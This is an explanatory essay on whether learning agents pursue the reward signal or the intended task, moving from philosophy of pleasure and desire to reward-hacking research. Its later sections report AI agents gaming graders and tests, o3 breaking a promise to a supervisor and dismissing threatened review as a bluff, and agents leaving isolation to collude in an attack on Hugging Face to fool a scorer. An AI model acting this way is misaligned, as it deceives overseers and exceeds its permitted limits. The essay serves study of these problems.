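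As far as Dayan knew in 2022, nobody had run the experiment with the three flavours. The theory also requires the brain to keep φ high until the signal from the gut arrives, and to remember which food caused that signal. Matching the signal to the food is difficult even over short gaps. When animals received nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart, they often confused the effects of the two.

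Dayan also speculates that there may be no external reward, only a large shaping function that estimates something like expected lifetime. Taken literally, this would give the animal no reason to prefer one policy over another, because the shaping bonuses would cancel out and every policy would earn the same total reward. Keramati and Gutkin's drive reduction avoids this problem because it doesn't multiply the next state's drive by γ, so when rewards are discounted, an animal earns more by staying healthy longer.

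### Happiness without reward, reward without happiness

Dayan's "liking" is only one candidate for what pleasure might be in a learning system. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) identify pleasure with the reward and define happiness as the discounted prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose a volunteer in a drug trial gets an injection that feels wonderful, and she learns from the feeling that she has received the harmful drug and not the placebo. The pleasure is a reward, but the news lowers her expected future reward by more than the pleasure adds, so by this definition she is unhappy.

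The two quantities also differ for the cleaning robot. Suppose it expects a return of 6 from cleaning a busy floor, with γ = 0.9. It covers the lens, receives a reward of 1 and realises that it can now expect a further return of 10. Its happiness at that step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 4. At the next step its happiness is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and it stays at 0 even though the robot receives the maximum reward forever. Daswani and Leike prove that any agent that fully understands its world has an expected happiness of zero. An agent built to maximise its return is therefore not maximising its happiness, which it could increase by keeping its expectations low.

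Daswani and Leike compared their definition of happiness with data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people chose between gambles and sure rewards and regularly rated their happiness. The definition's average correlation with people's ratings was 0.56, against 0.59 for a model in which happiness is accumulated reward. They call this inconclusive because the expected reward in the experiment was close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

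*Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, addresses part of the question of whether an artificial agent feels anything. Butlin points out that a simple network in training usually gets its reward after it has finished processing an input, so the reward can't affect how the network evaluates that input. A better candidate for something like pleasure is the value network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, because it evaluates possible positions and so influences the next move. If so, people who compare the reward signal to pleasure may be using the wrong quantity.

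Carruthers also links pleasure to the evaluation of options, and argues that it represents adaptive value. On the rival view, pleasure is a command meaning "more of this!", where "this" is the experience itself. Carruthers points out that if such commands drive every decision, people act only to get experiences for themselves. If pleasure instead represents the value of things, the pleasure of eating a peach is about the peach.

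According to Carruthers's account of desire in *Pleasure and Desire*, when you consider going for a swim, your brain responds to the imagined swim with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how you represent the swim. Pleasure therefore helps you choose the swim without being your goal. This is a coherent alternative to hedonism, but imagined pleasure would guide a hedonist's choice in the same way, so you can't tell from the process alone whether you are a hedonist.

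### How a signal can produce desires about the world

In 2004, Timothy Schroeder proposed a philosophical theory to explain how desires can be about things other than pleasure even if a simple signal trains the brain. He developed it with Nomy Arpaly. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes the theory and argues for changing it.

According to Arpaly and Schroeder, to desire something for its own sake is for your brain to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it as having happened contributes to a learning signal. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, takes a correct step and his partner smiles. If the smile sets off a positive learning signal, Juan wanted the smile, or something it stands for, such as approval. Although the signal is in his brain, the thing he desires is in the world, and he need not care about the signal or know that it exists.

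Pober objects that Arpaly and Schroeder's theory gets some ordinary desires wrong. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child, his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. The theory implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the bar. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge had always wanted a certain taste and didn't know that frog legs had it, but it seems more natural to say that she acquired a new desire.

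Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move you before you get what you want, whereas the brain registers the reward only when you get it. Pober therefore identifies desires with the reward system's predictions. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this option because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober thinks they have the wrong idea of desire, and Carruthers agrees that desires can be correct or incorrect.

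Roughly, Arpaly and Schroeder find desires in the reward function, and Pober finds them in the value function. This makes a practical difference in addiction. If an addict's brain predicts far more reward than the drug delivers, Arpaly and Schroeder can say that the addict is acting on a faulty prediction rather than a desire, which reduces the addict's responsibility. Pober has to say that the addict really does desire the drug.

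The cleaning robot's reward function responds to images without dirt, so on the original theory the robot wants such images. On Pober's version, its desires depend on what its value function has learned to assign high value to, which could be clean floors, clean images or high readings. Neither theory guarantees that the robot wants clean floors, but Pober's version at least explains how it could, even though its reward function has never had access to a clean floor.

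Sripada's account of attachment suggests how a person could come to want something so specific. Evolution can't have supplied a reward for the Detroit Lions, the team the child in the earlier example comes to love. Sripada treats the innate "reward function" as shorthand for a basis that directs attachment towards whatever the surroundings offer. The same child in another city might have loved another team. A designer who copied this process would choose the basis for an agent's attachments but let experience determine much of what the agent becomes attached to.

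All these accounts assume that a person has a reward function. Butlin doubts this in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*. Psychologists widely accept that people have several systems for learning values, and if each uses its own reward function, no single function defines what a person pursues. Juechems and Summerfield's criticisms also raise the possibility that people have no reward function at all.

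Butlin asks whether an AI could serve people by learning their reward functions. A life full of innate rewards would probably include food, good relationships and little pain, as well as knowledge if learning is itself rewarding. But what counts as a rewarding life depends on where the person ends and the environment begins. If the "agent" is a part of the brain that receives signals from the rest, a lifetime of electrical stimulation could count as highly rewarding. Butlin treats this as a warning against using reward to measure what is good for someone.

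### The experience machine

In a 1974 thought experiment, Robert Nozick asked whether people would connect to a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. While connected, they would believe the experiences were real. Many philosophers judge that a life in the machine wouldn't be good, even if it were more pleasant than the alternative. If people really would refuse to connect, they must care about something besides how their lives feel.

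But they might refuse simply because they prefer the life they already have, a tendency known as status quo bias. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along, and whether they would leave if given the chance. The students read different descriptions of their real lives.

| What awaits them outside | Share who would leave |
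|---|---|
| No information | 54% |
| Life in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Only about half the students chose to leave, even with a fortune waiting, whereas nearly everyone should have left if contact with reality mattered more than anything else. A preference for the status quo therefore probably explains some of the refusals in Nozick's version. The results don't support hedonism either. About half the students would have given up a familiar life for an unknown one just because it was real, and those who stayed may have been thinking of the people they knew inside. The groups were small, and the students were only imagining the choice. The safest conclusion is that people care about how their lives feel and about other things too, but we can't tell from these answers how much each matters.

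### Refusing a reward

People make a similar choice in real life when they avoid an addictive drug. Steven Byrnes uses this case to show that a learner need not pursue every reward it can foresee. Someone who has never taken the drug may be convinced that it would feel better than anything they have done, and still avoid it because they care about their health, work and family and expect addiction to damage all three.

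This fits Byrnes's reply to Demski that an agent uses its value function to choose between plans. The person's value function gives the drug a low score, and the reward could raise that score only after the person had taken the drug. Byrnes's case thus extends Hibbard's point about methamphetamine to agents that acquired their goals from rewards.

A learned value can keep someone from trying a drug, but may be too weak to stop them after many doses. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. In vulnerable people, repeated use makes the dopamine system more reactive to cues for the drug, and this can last for years. They may then feel intense urges to take a drug they no longer expect to enjoy and sincerely want to give up.

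A designer might welcome an agent that can refuse to wirehead, as sensible people refuse heroin, but such an agent could also refuse rewards that the designer wants it to have. For example, the robot that scrubs speckled tiles might stay out of the room where its owner rewards it for leaving them alone, much as the rock-collecting agent avoided the user who would have corrected it.

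## Whether trained AI agents pursue the signal or the task

A learner can foresee a reward and refuse it, as a person does when turning down heroin. Whether an artificial agent would do the same depends on what training has made it pursue. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not, in general, the "optimization target" of the agents that reinforcement learning produces. He was responding to the assumption that an agent trained with rewards must end up wanting them.

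### What the update does with a reward

Turner's argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, the kind of algorithm that Fox and Loewenstein discuss. For a single action a in state s with reward r, the update to the network's settings θ becomes:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The step size α is a small positive number, and the baseline b is usually a running average of recent rewards. An above-average reward makes the action more likely, and a below-average one makes it less likely.

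Suppose the cleaning robot's policy stores a score for each of two actions and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. It cleans with probability 0.8 and covers the lens with probability 0.2. Let b be 0.5 and α be 1, which is large enough to make the changes easy to see. If the robot cleans and receives 0.7, the probability of cleaning rises from 0.8 to about 0.81. If it covers the lens and receives 1, the probability of covering rises from 0.2 to about 0.36.

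The reward enters the update formula only as a multiplier, so the network doesn't need to receive it as an input or represent it. On Turner's account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action. If a robot cleaned because it detected crumbs, the update strengthens the link between detecting crumbs and cleaning, and the robot may come to care about crumbs without ever representing reward.

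If such a robot later learned how its training works, it could refuse the cloth because the reward would make it care less about what it values now. Hibbard gave the same reason for refusing methamphetamine, and Turner thinks it is why most people avoid wireheading. The argument applies only to a robot that already cares about the floor, since one that tries the cloth early in training gets the jump from 0.2 to 0.36.

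Turner disputes the common objection that trained agents should want reward because training selects for agents that collect a lot of it. He argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If every rewarded object in training is red, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, few people make leaving descendants their main aim, even though evolution selected people for it.

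This reply shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it's unlikely. Reward accompanies red objects in one task and tidy floors in another. For an agent trained on thousands of different tasks, meeting the grader's criteria may be the only goal that earns reward in all of them.

### Planners and language models

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. The clearest case is a planner that picks the plan it predicts will bring the most reward, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent did with the delusion box.

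Turner accepts that an idealised planner would behave this way but doubts that trained networks resemble one. Part of the disagreement comes from using "agent" for both the training algorithm and the network it produces. The algorithm is built to increase expected reward, but the network may pursue anything that scored well in training.

Language models weaken one of Turner's original arguments. He expected agents to develop other aims before they learned what reward was, as children come to love their friends before they hear of dopamine. But when reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and cheating AIs, so the updates can strengthen thoughts about reward. Turner has conceded this and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't make it an agent's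 main motive.

### What would tell them apart

Turner's test is to make an agent choose between completing a task and getting the reward without completing it. His forecast would be wrong if an agent chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without having been told to maximise reward or trained on demonstrations of doing so. The agent would also have to try to influence the signal itself, not just exploit a badly written task.

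The table applies the same idea to the cleaning robot.

| What the robot learns | If it wants a clean floor | If it wants a high signal |
|---|---|---|
| The camera shows the floor accurately | Cleans | Cleans |
| A cloth would produce a perfect reading | Leaves the lens alone | Covers the lens |
| Every reading today will be 0 | Cleans | Stops |
| The software now scores how straight the rug lies | Cleans | Straightens the rug |

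Ordinary training usually resembles the first row, and reward hacking doesn't always distinguish the two robots either. A robot that sweeps dirt into the hallway might want a high signal or bare tiles. The motive becomes clearer when a change in the robot's beliefs about the scoring changes its behaviour.

### An agent that wanted neither

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example of an agent learning the wrong goal. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

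The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to move right. Such an agent often hits the coin by accident, so success rates alone can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

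Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. One agent earned reward only for opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Another agent, which had learned to find yellow lines in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

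The CoinRun agent's policy had learned to move in a particular direction instead of towards the coin, while its value function had learned to favour a particular location. This complicates Byrnes's suggestion that an agent's goals are in its value function, at least for agents that act directly from a policy.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the designer still has to realise that the coin's position needs varying.

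CoinRun supports Turner's claim that an agent trained on reward need not pursue reward. But the agent also didn't learn to pursue the coin, as its designer intended, even though the reward function was correct. The experiment couldn't have revealed much reward-seeking anyway, since the agent saw only the game's pixels and could affect its score only by playing.

### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave language models direct control of the reward signal. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions.

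| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The external score for a summary was its ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The researchers used the policy-gradient update above, with a moving average of rewards as the baseline.

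When Llama's reward on summarisation came from its own grades, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Under external grading, both were about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its own grades on arithmetic, but still reached an accuracy of 0.75.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. On the other two tasks, which have clear right answers, grades that didn't set the reward were almost uninflated or slightly too low.

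The update explains most of this, even if the model has no desire for reward. In the Selfgrade condition, a high grade is followed by a high reward, so the update makes high grades more likely. It also strengthens the answer that came before the grade, however bad that answer was. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, the baseline is too, so r − b is almost zero and the summaries have little chance to improve. In the Honest condition, nothing penalised the model for a wrong grade, so overconfidence could persist.

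Africa and Ting also prove that an optimal agent would always choose the manipulating action if it is always available and always gives a reward of 1. If honest work earns at most 0.2 per step on average, replacing one manipulating step with honest work lowers the reward by at least 0.8. Trained agents can fall well short of optimal, however, as Metoyer's agents with a reset button did. The experiment shows that a learner will inflate a signal it controls, but it can't show whether the model would seek out such control, because the researchers built it into the task.

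### Gridworlds for language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid puzzles into text and gave them to four language models. Each puzzle discussed here has an observed reward and a hidden score that reflects what the designer wanted. The prompts showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the available actions, but contained nothing about goals, rewards or safety. These are some of the averages over 100 episodes.

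| Puzzle | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In tomato watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, much as the cloth makes every tile look clean. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was well above its hidden score, which is consistent with some use of the bucket. But the maximum observed reward was about 55, so a competent reward-seeker would have done far better.

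The other puzzles also show little sign of reward-seeking. In the absent supervisor puzzle, a short path crosses a tile that reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the short path even when a supervisor was present and taking it lowered their reward. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow to trigger its reward repeatedly, but this earned less than Qwen's complete laps.

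Good behaviour was just as hard to interpret. Safe interruptibility tests whether an agent avoids or disables a tile that may shut it down. Qwen scored very well because it wrongly treated the tile as an item to collect and walked into it. After the shutdown, it wrote that the item "must have been picked up."

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored badly on both measures, with no such gap between them. After training on absent supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In the boat race, the two largest models reached an observed reward of about 22 by going back and forth, while their hidden scores ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50 on both measures.

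The models settled on the first strategy that earned reward. They never tried the better one, so training couldn't reinforce it. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. A longer memory of past steps, finer credit for individual steps and a bonus for varied output didn't solve it either. Turner relies on limited exploration to keep an agent from discovering the cloth, but here it also kept the agents from discovering the task.

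### Reward hacking in more capable models

Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning on many coding tasks, often with automated tests supplying the reward. A model can pass such tests by cheating, and learning to do so can lead it to cheat on other tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

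In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that rewarding overt cheating in training also increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) connects this result with models learning to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. One partial remedy is to change the training instructions to permit the cheating, which reduces the conflict between what the developer asked for and what the grader rewarded.

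Neither result identifies the motive. A model that has learned to make tests pass will cheat on new coding tasks whether or not it cares about reward. It could misbehave more widely because it wants approval, or because it has learned to act like an AI that breaks rules.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the automated scorer worked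 so that they could fool it, and less by stealing answers.

This is some of the strongest non-experimental evidence that agents can pursue a score at the expense of the task. The agents could already produce answers that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Their behaviour therefore followed their beliefs about the scoring, as the rug-straightening robot's does.

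But a wish for their own reward doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to give the others information. Agents also joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their peers, even though they recognised it was outside their assignment. They may have wanted the group to pass, or "finding a way to pass" may have become a goal in itself.

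METR also had to rely heavily on AI tools to analyse the records, and it says these tools are often unreliable. It couldn't run new tests on the main model involved, and it didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The records show what the agents wrote about their reasons, but not what they would have done if they had believed something different about the scorer.

### Reasoning about the grader

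Researchers can look for reward-seeking in a model's written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) at OpenAI studied versions of the model o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly discussed how a task might be scored or monitored, even on tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. On alignment tests, the share of responses mentioning that it might be taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

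The OpenAI researchers also gave this model some of the tests from the Anthropic study and found no misaligned behaviour. This may be because successful reward hacking had stayed rare during this part of its training. A model can therefore reason a lot about reward without showing the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic found.

Later safety training didn't reliably remove the model's reasoning about the grader. On an impossible coding task, its frequency fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where the model could falsify records, the frequency fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest, or to think about the grader without writing it down.

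Some evidence comes from models' internal representations rather than from what they write. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The policy-gradient update doesn't require a network to represent how it is scored, but at least one network did and used that information.

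### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues devised a more direct test. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers coding style f and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. In the other copy's, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party wants, never how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

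$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader wants } f)-R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where R is how often a copy uses style f. If the copies use it 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another party matters because a helpful model that learned only that graders like f might assume that users like it too.

The researchers applied this to four versions of o3 saved before safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more strongly. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

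They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
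|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so by default it behaved much as if the grader rewarded finishing at any cost. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same widening gap.

The method also gave sensible results on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more strongly. The method did less well on a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

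This is better evidence about motive than a count of cheating incidents, because the experiment changed the model's belief and measured the effect on its behavior. But it comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and the documents could have changed more than the intended belief. It also doesn't meet Turner's test, because the late version of o3 chose the outcome it thought the grader would reward but had no chance to alter the signal itself.

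A simpler experiment comes closer to offering reward without the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after seeing a stray note indicating that the grader rewarded even ones. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that late versions followed such hints over the instruction more often than early ones did. The late versions sometimes did so even after being told that this would be misaligned or that people would review their reasoning. In some cases, the model decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

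A model might follow these hints because it wants reward for its own sake, or because reward protects some other aim, for instance by keeping developers from retraining it. The difference matters once graders lose their power over the model, because a model that used reward only to protect another aim would then have no reason to keep pleasing the graders. In the discussion of the toy experiment, one commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid such obvious cheating. The reply was that this model hadn't yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think that cheating would have bad consequences for it. The model's reasoning was also so long and convoluted that it supported almost any interpretation.

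## How rewards over world features are misspecified

An agent that ignored its reward signal and pursued exactly the features its designer wrote down could still do harm if the designer chose the wrong ones.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a simple account of what the right ones would be. A trajectory, ξ, is everything that happens in one run of the agent. Each feature ω, such as the number of tiles the robot cleaned, is present in the trajectory with some strength λ. A person likes or dislikes the feature to some degree R, and the return is the sum of strengths times weights:

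$$G(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega$$

Suppose a robot's owner gives each clean tile a weight of 1 and each scratch on the floor a weight of −3. A run with five clean tiles and two scratches has a return of 5 − 6 = −1.

But the owner may not know what happened. If both scratches are under the sofa, she believes the run had five clean tiles and no scratches, so she rates it 5. Lang and Forré therefore interpret her rating using the feature strengths she believes the run had, not the true ones. Software that accounts for her not seeing under the sofa will attribute the 5 to clean tiles and infer nothing about scratches. If she later sees a run with five clean tiles and one scratch and rates it 2, the software can infer a weight of −3 for each scratch. It can then correctly score the earlier run at −1, even though she still doesn't know about its two scratches.

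Her feedback is enough to score a trajectory if its true strengths are a weighted combination of strengths she has believed in. Here, doubling what she saw in the later run and subtracting what she saw in the earlier one gives five clean tiles and two scratches. If she had never seen a scratch, any weight on scratches would fit her ratings. The method also needs a correct list of her features and knowledge of what she believed each time. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has such a list. They suggest that the internal features of large AI models might substitute for it, but they haven't tested this.

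### Features nobody mentioned

Suppose the robot has 10 units of effort to divide between cleaning and repairs. The true value of its work is the square root of its cleaning effort plus the square root of its repair effort. It starts with 4 units on each, and the designer rewards only cleaning.

| Cleaning | Repairs | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 |
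| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the robot uses its two idle units, and the owner benefits. After that, it can only clean more by repairing less, and she ends up worse off than at the start. A designer who checked the results at 6 and 4 would have thought the reward was working well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this problem in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its reward falls to its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were above that level, the robot could trade some of it for a little more of a feature the reward includes.

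This isn't always bad for the owner. If true value were simply cleaning plus repairs, 10 units of cleaning and no repairs would be better than 4 of each. The harm in the example comes from diminishing returns, since the tenth unit of cleaning is worth much less than the first unit of repairs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under conditions like these, maximising any incomplete reward eventually makes the person worse off, and that the loss has no limit if the missing features can fall far enough. Here the loss is limited because repairs can't fall below 0.

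In one application of the model, the designers of a website that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four levels can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Setting all four to 5 gives a total value of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure, so suppose the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The system then maximizes its reward by setting those two to about 7.07 each and the others to 0, which gives a total value of only 14.1.

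One remedy is to make the robot leave unmentioned features as they are. It would then stop at 6 and 4, which is better than where it started. But the robot would have to know which features to preserve, and the designer left those out of the reward. Inverse reward design avoids part of this difficulty by treating the weight on an unfamiliar feature as unknown.

The owner could also keep changing the reward, for instance by switching it to repairs once the robot reaches 6 and 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular changes like this can guarantee improvement, but only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't obstruct changes to its reward. If the robot could be wasteful, it might destroy a lot of something the reward omits for a tiny gain, and the owner's safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Silver and Sutton propose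 a similar remedy, adjusting rewards from user feedback, but Byrnes objects that a capable agent would obstruct the changes.

### Features that stand in for others

Designers also reward a feature that usually accompanies what they want. The boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for making progress around it. Researchers at OpenAI used the score as an agent's reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes how the agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

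The agent actually hit every target it got points for, so it didn't tamper with anything. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a badly designed shaping reward, meant to help the agent learn to finish the race. With the potential-based shaping that Dayan uses to explain liking, the agent would have earned nothing for going in a full circle, but the designer would still have needed a separate reward for finishing.

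Even a small reward for a means to a goal can outweigh the reward for the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states: an ordinary one, a stepping stone and a goal. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in the ordinary state before it can try again. If the goal gives a reward of 100 and the agent can reach it once every 1,000 steps, it averages 0.1 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, the agent maximizes its reward by staying there forever. The true reward there is −1, so by the true reward it does worse than an agent that never leaves the ordinary state.

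Suppose a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true rewards for cleaning them are 1, 1.5 and 2. A designer can safely use a stand-in reward of 1 for each room if the robot cannot act at random, but not if it can.

| Plan | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic, and the bedroom with a probability of 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

A written reward can favour a plan that is worse under the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that this problem is general. It calls a written reward unhackable if no change of policy raises the written return while lowering the true one. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, this holds only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how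 often the agent takes each action in each state. Small changes in the agent's action probabilities can shift those frequencies in any direction, so unless one of the two conditions is met, some shift raises the written return and lowers the true one.

Considering only policies that score well on the written reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't rule out hacking. With a finite list of policies, some imperfect but unhackable reward always exists, though it may not be useful.

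Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, even though an agent is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward also won't necessarily be hacked, since training may never find the policies that the reward misranks.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding standard. If a written reward correlates with the true reward under some existing policy, it is hacked when maximising it gives a worse true result than that policy did. If cleaning and true value were correlated under the old policy, the robot that stopped doing repairs hacked its reward, because its true value fell from 4 to 3.16. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method for correcting a written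 reward and proves that the corrected reward can't be hacked in this sense. The owner won't end up worse off than under the old policy, but the robot may still fall far short of the best it could do.

### Features that change their meaning

A reward defined over a complete and correct list of features can still fail if the agent's model of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model contains. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and its goal would then no longer refer to anything in the model.

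De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the agent's old model to its new one. The agent looks for a mapping between the models that lets each reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, then gives each state in the new model the score of the matching state in the old one. He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The best mapping his program found matched the old right-hand end to the new one, so the agent kept its goal.

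The middle position of the longer corridor had no clear match in the old corridor, and the mapping divided it about equally between the old corridor's two inner positions. If the agent had wanted to stand second from the left, it would have given the middle position a value of about 0.5, and the original goal doesn't determine whether that's right. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He still prefers it to a goal defined over the agent's inputs, which would still apply after any change of model but would encourage the agent to tamper with those inputs.

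A designer could try to avoid translation by telling the robot that "dirt" means whatever its owner means by it. Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why this is hard. People infer most of the things they value rather than observing them, so the owner's "dirt" is a variable in her model of the world. She wants there to be no dirt, not just to believe that there is none. But the variable may not correspond to anything outside her model, just as someone might care about the happiness of ghosts.

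In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People rank a world lower if they notice mass graves in the news pictures, but they miss killings that don't make the news. The AI concludes that people want mass killings to go unreported. Watching what people do doesn't solve this, since people's choices don't show how much they value the happiness of strangers whose lives they can't affect.

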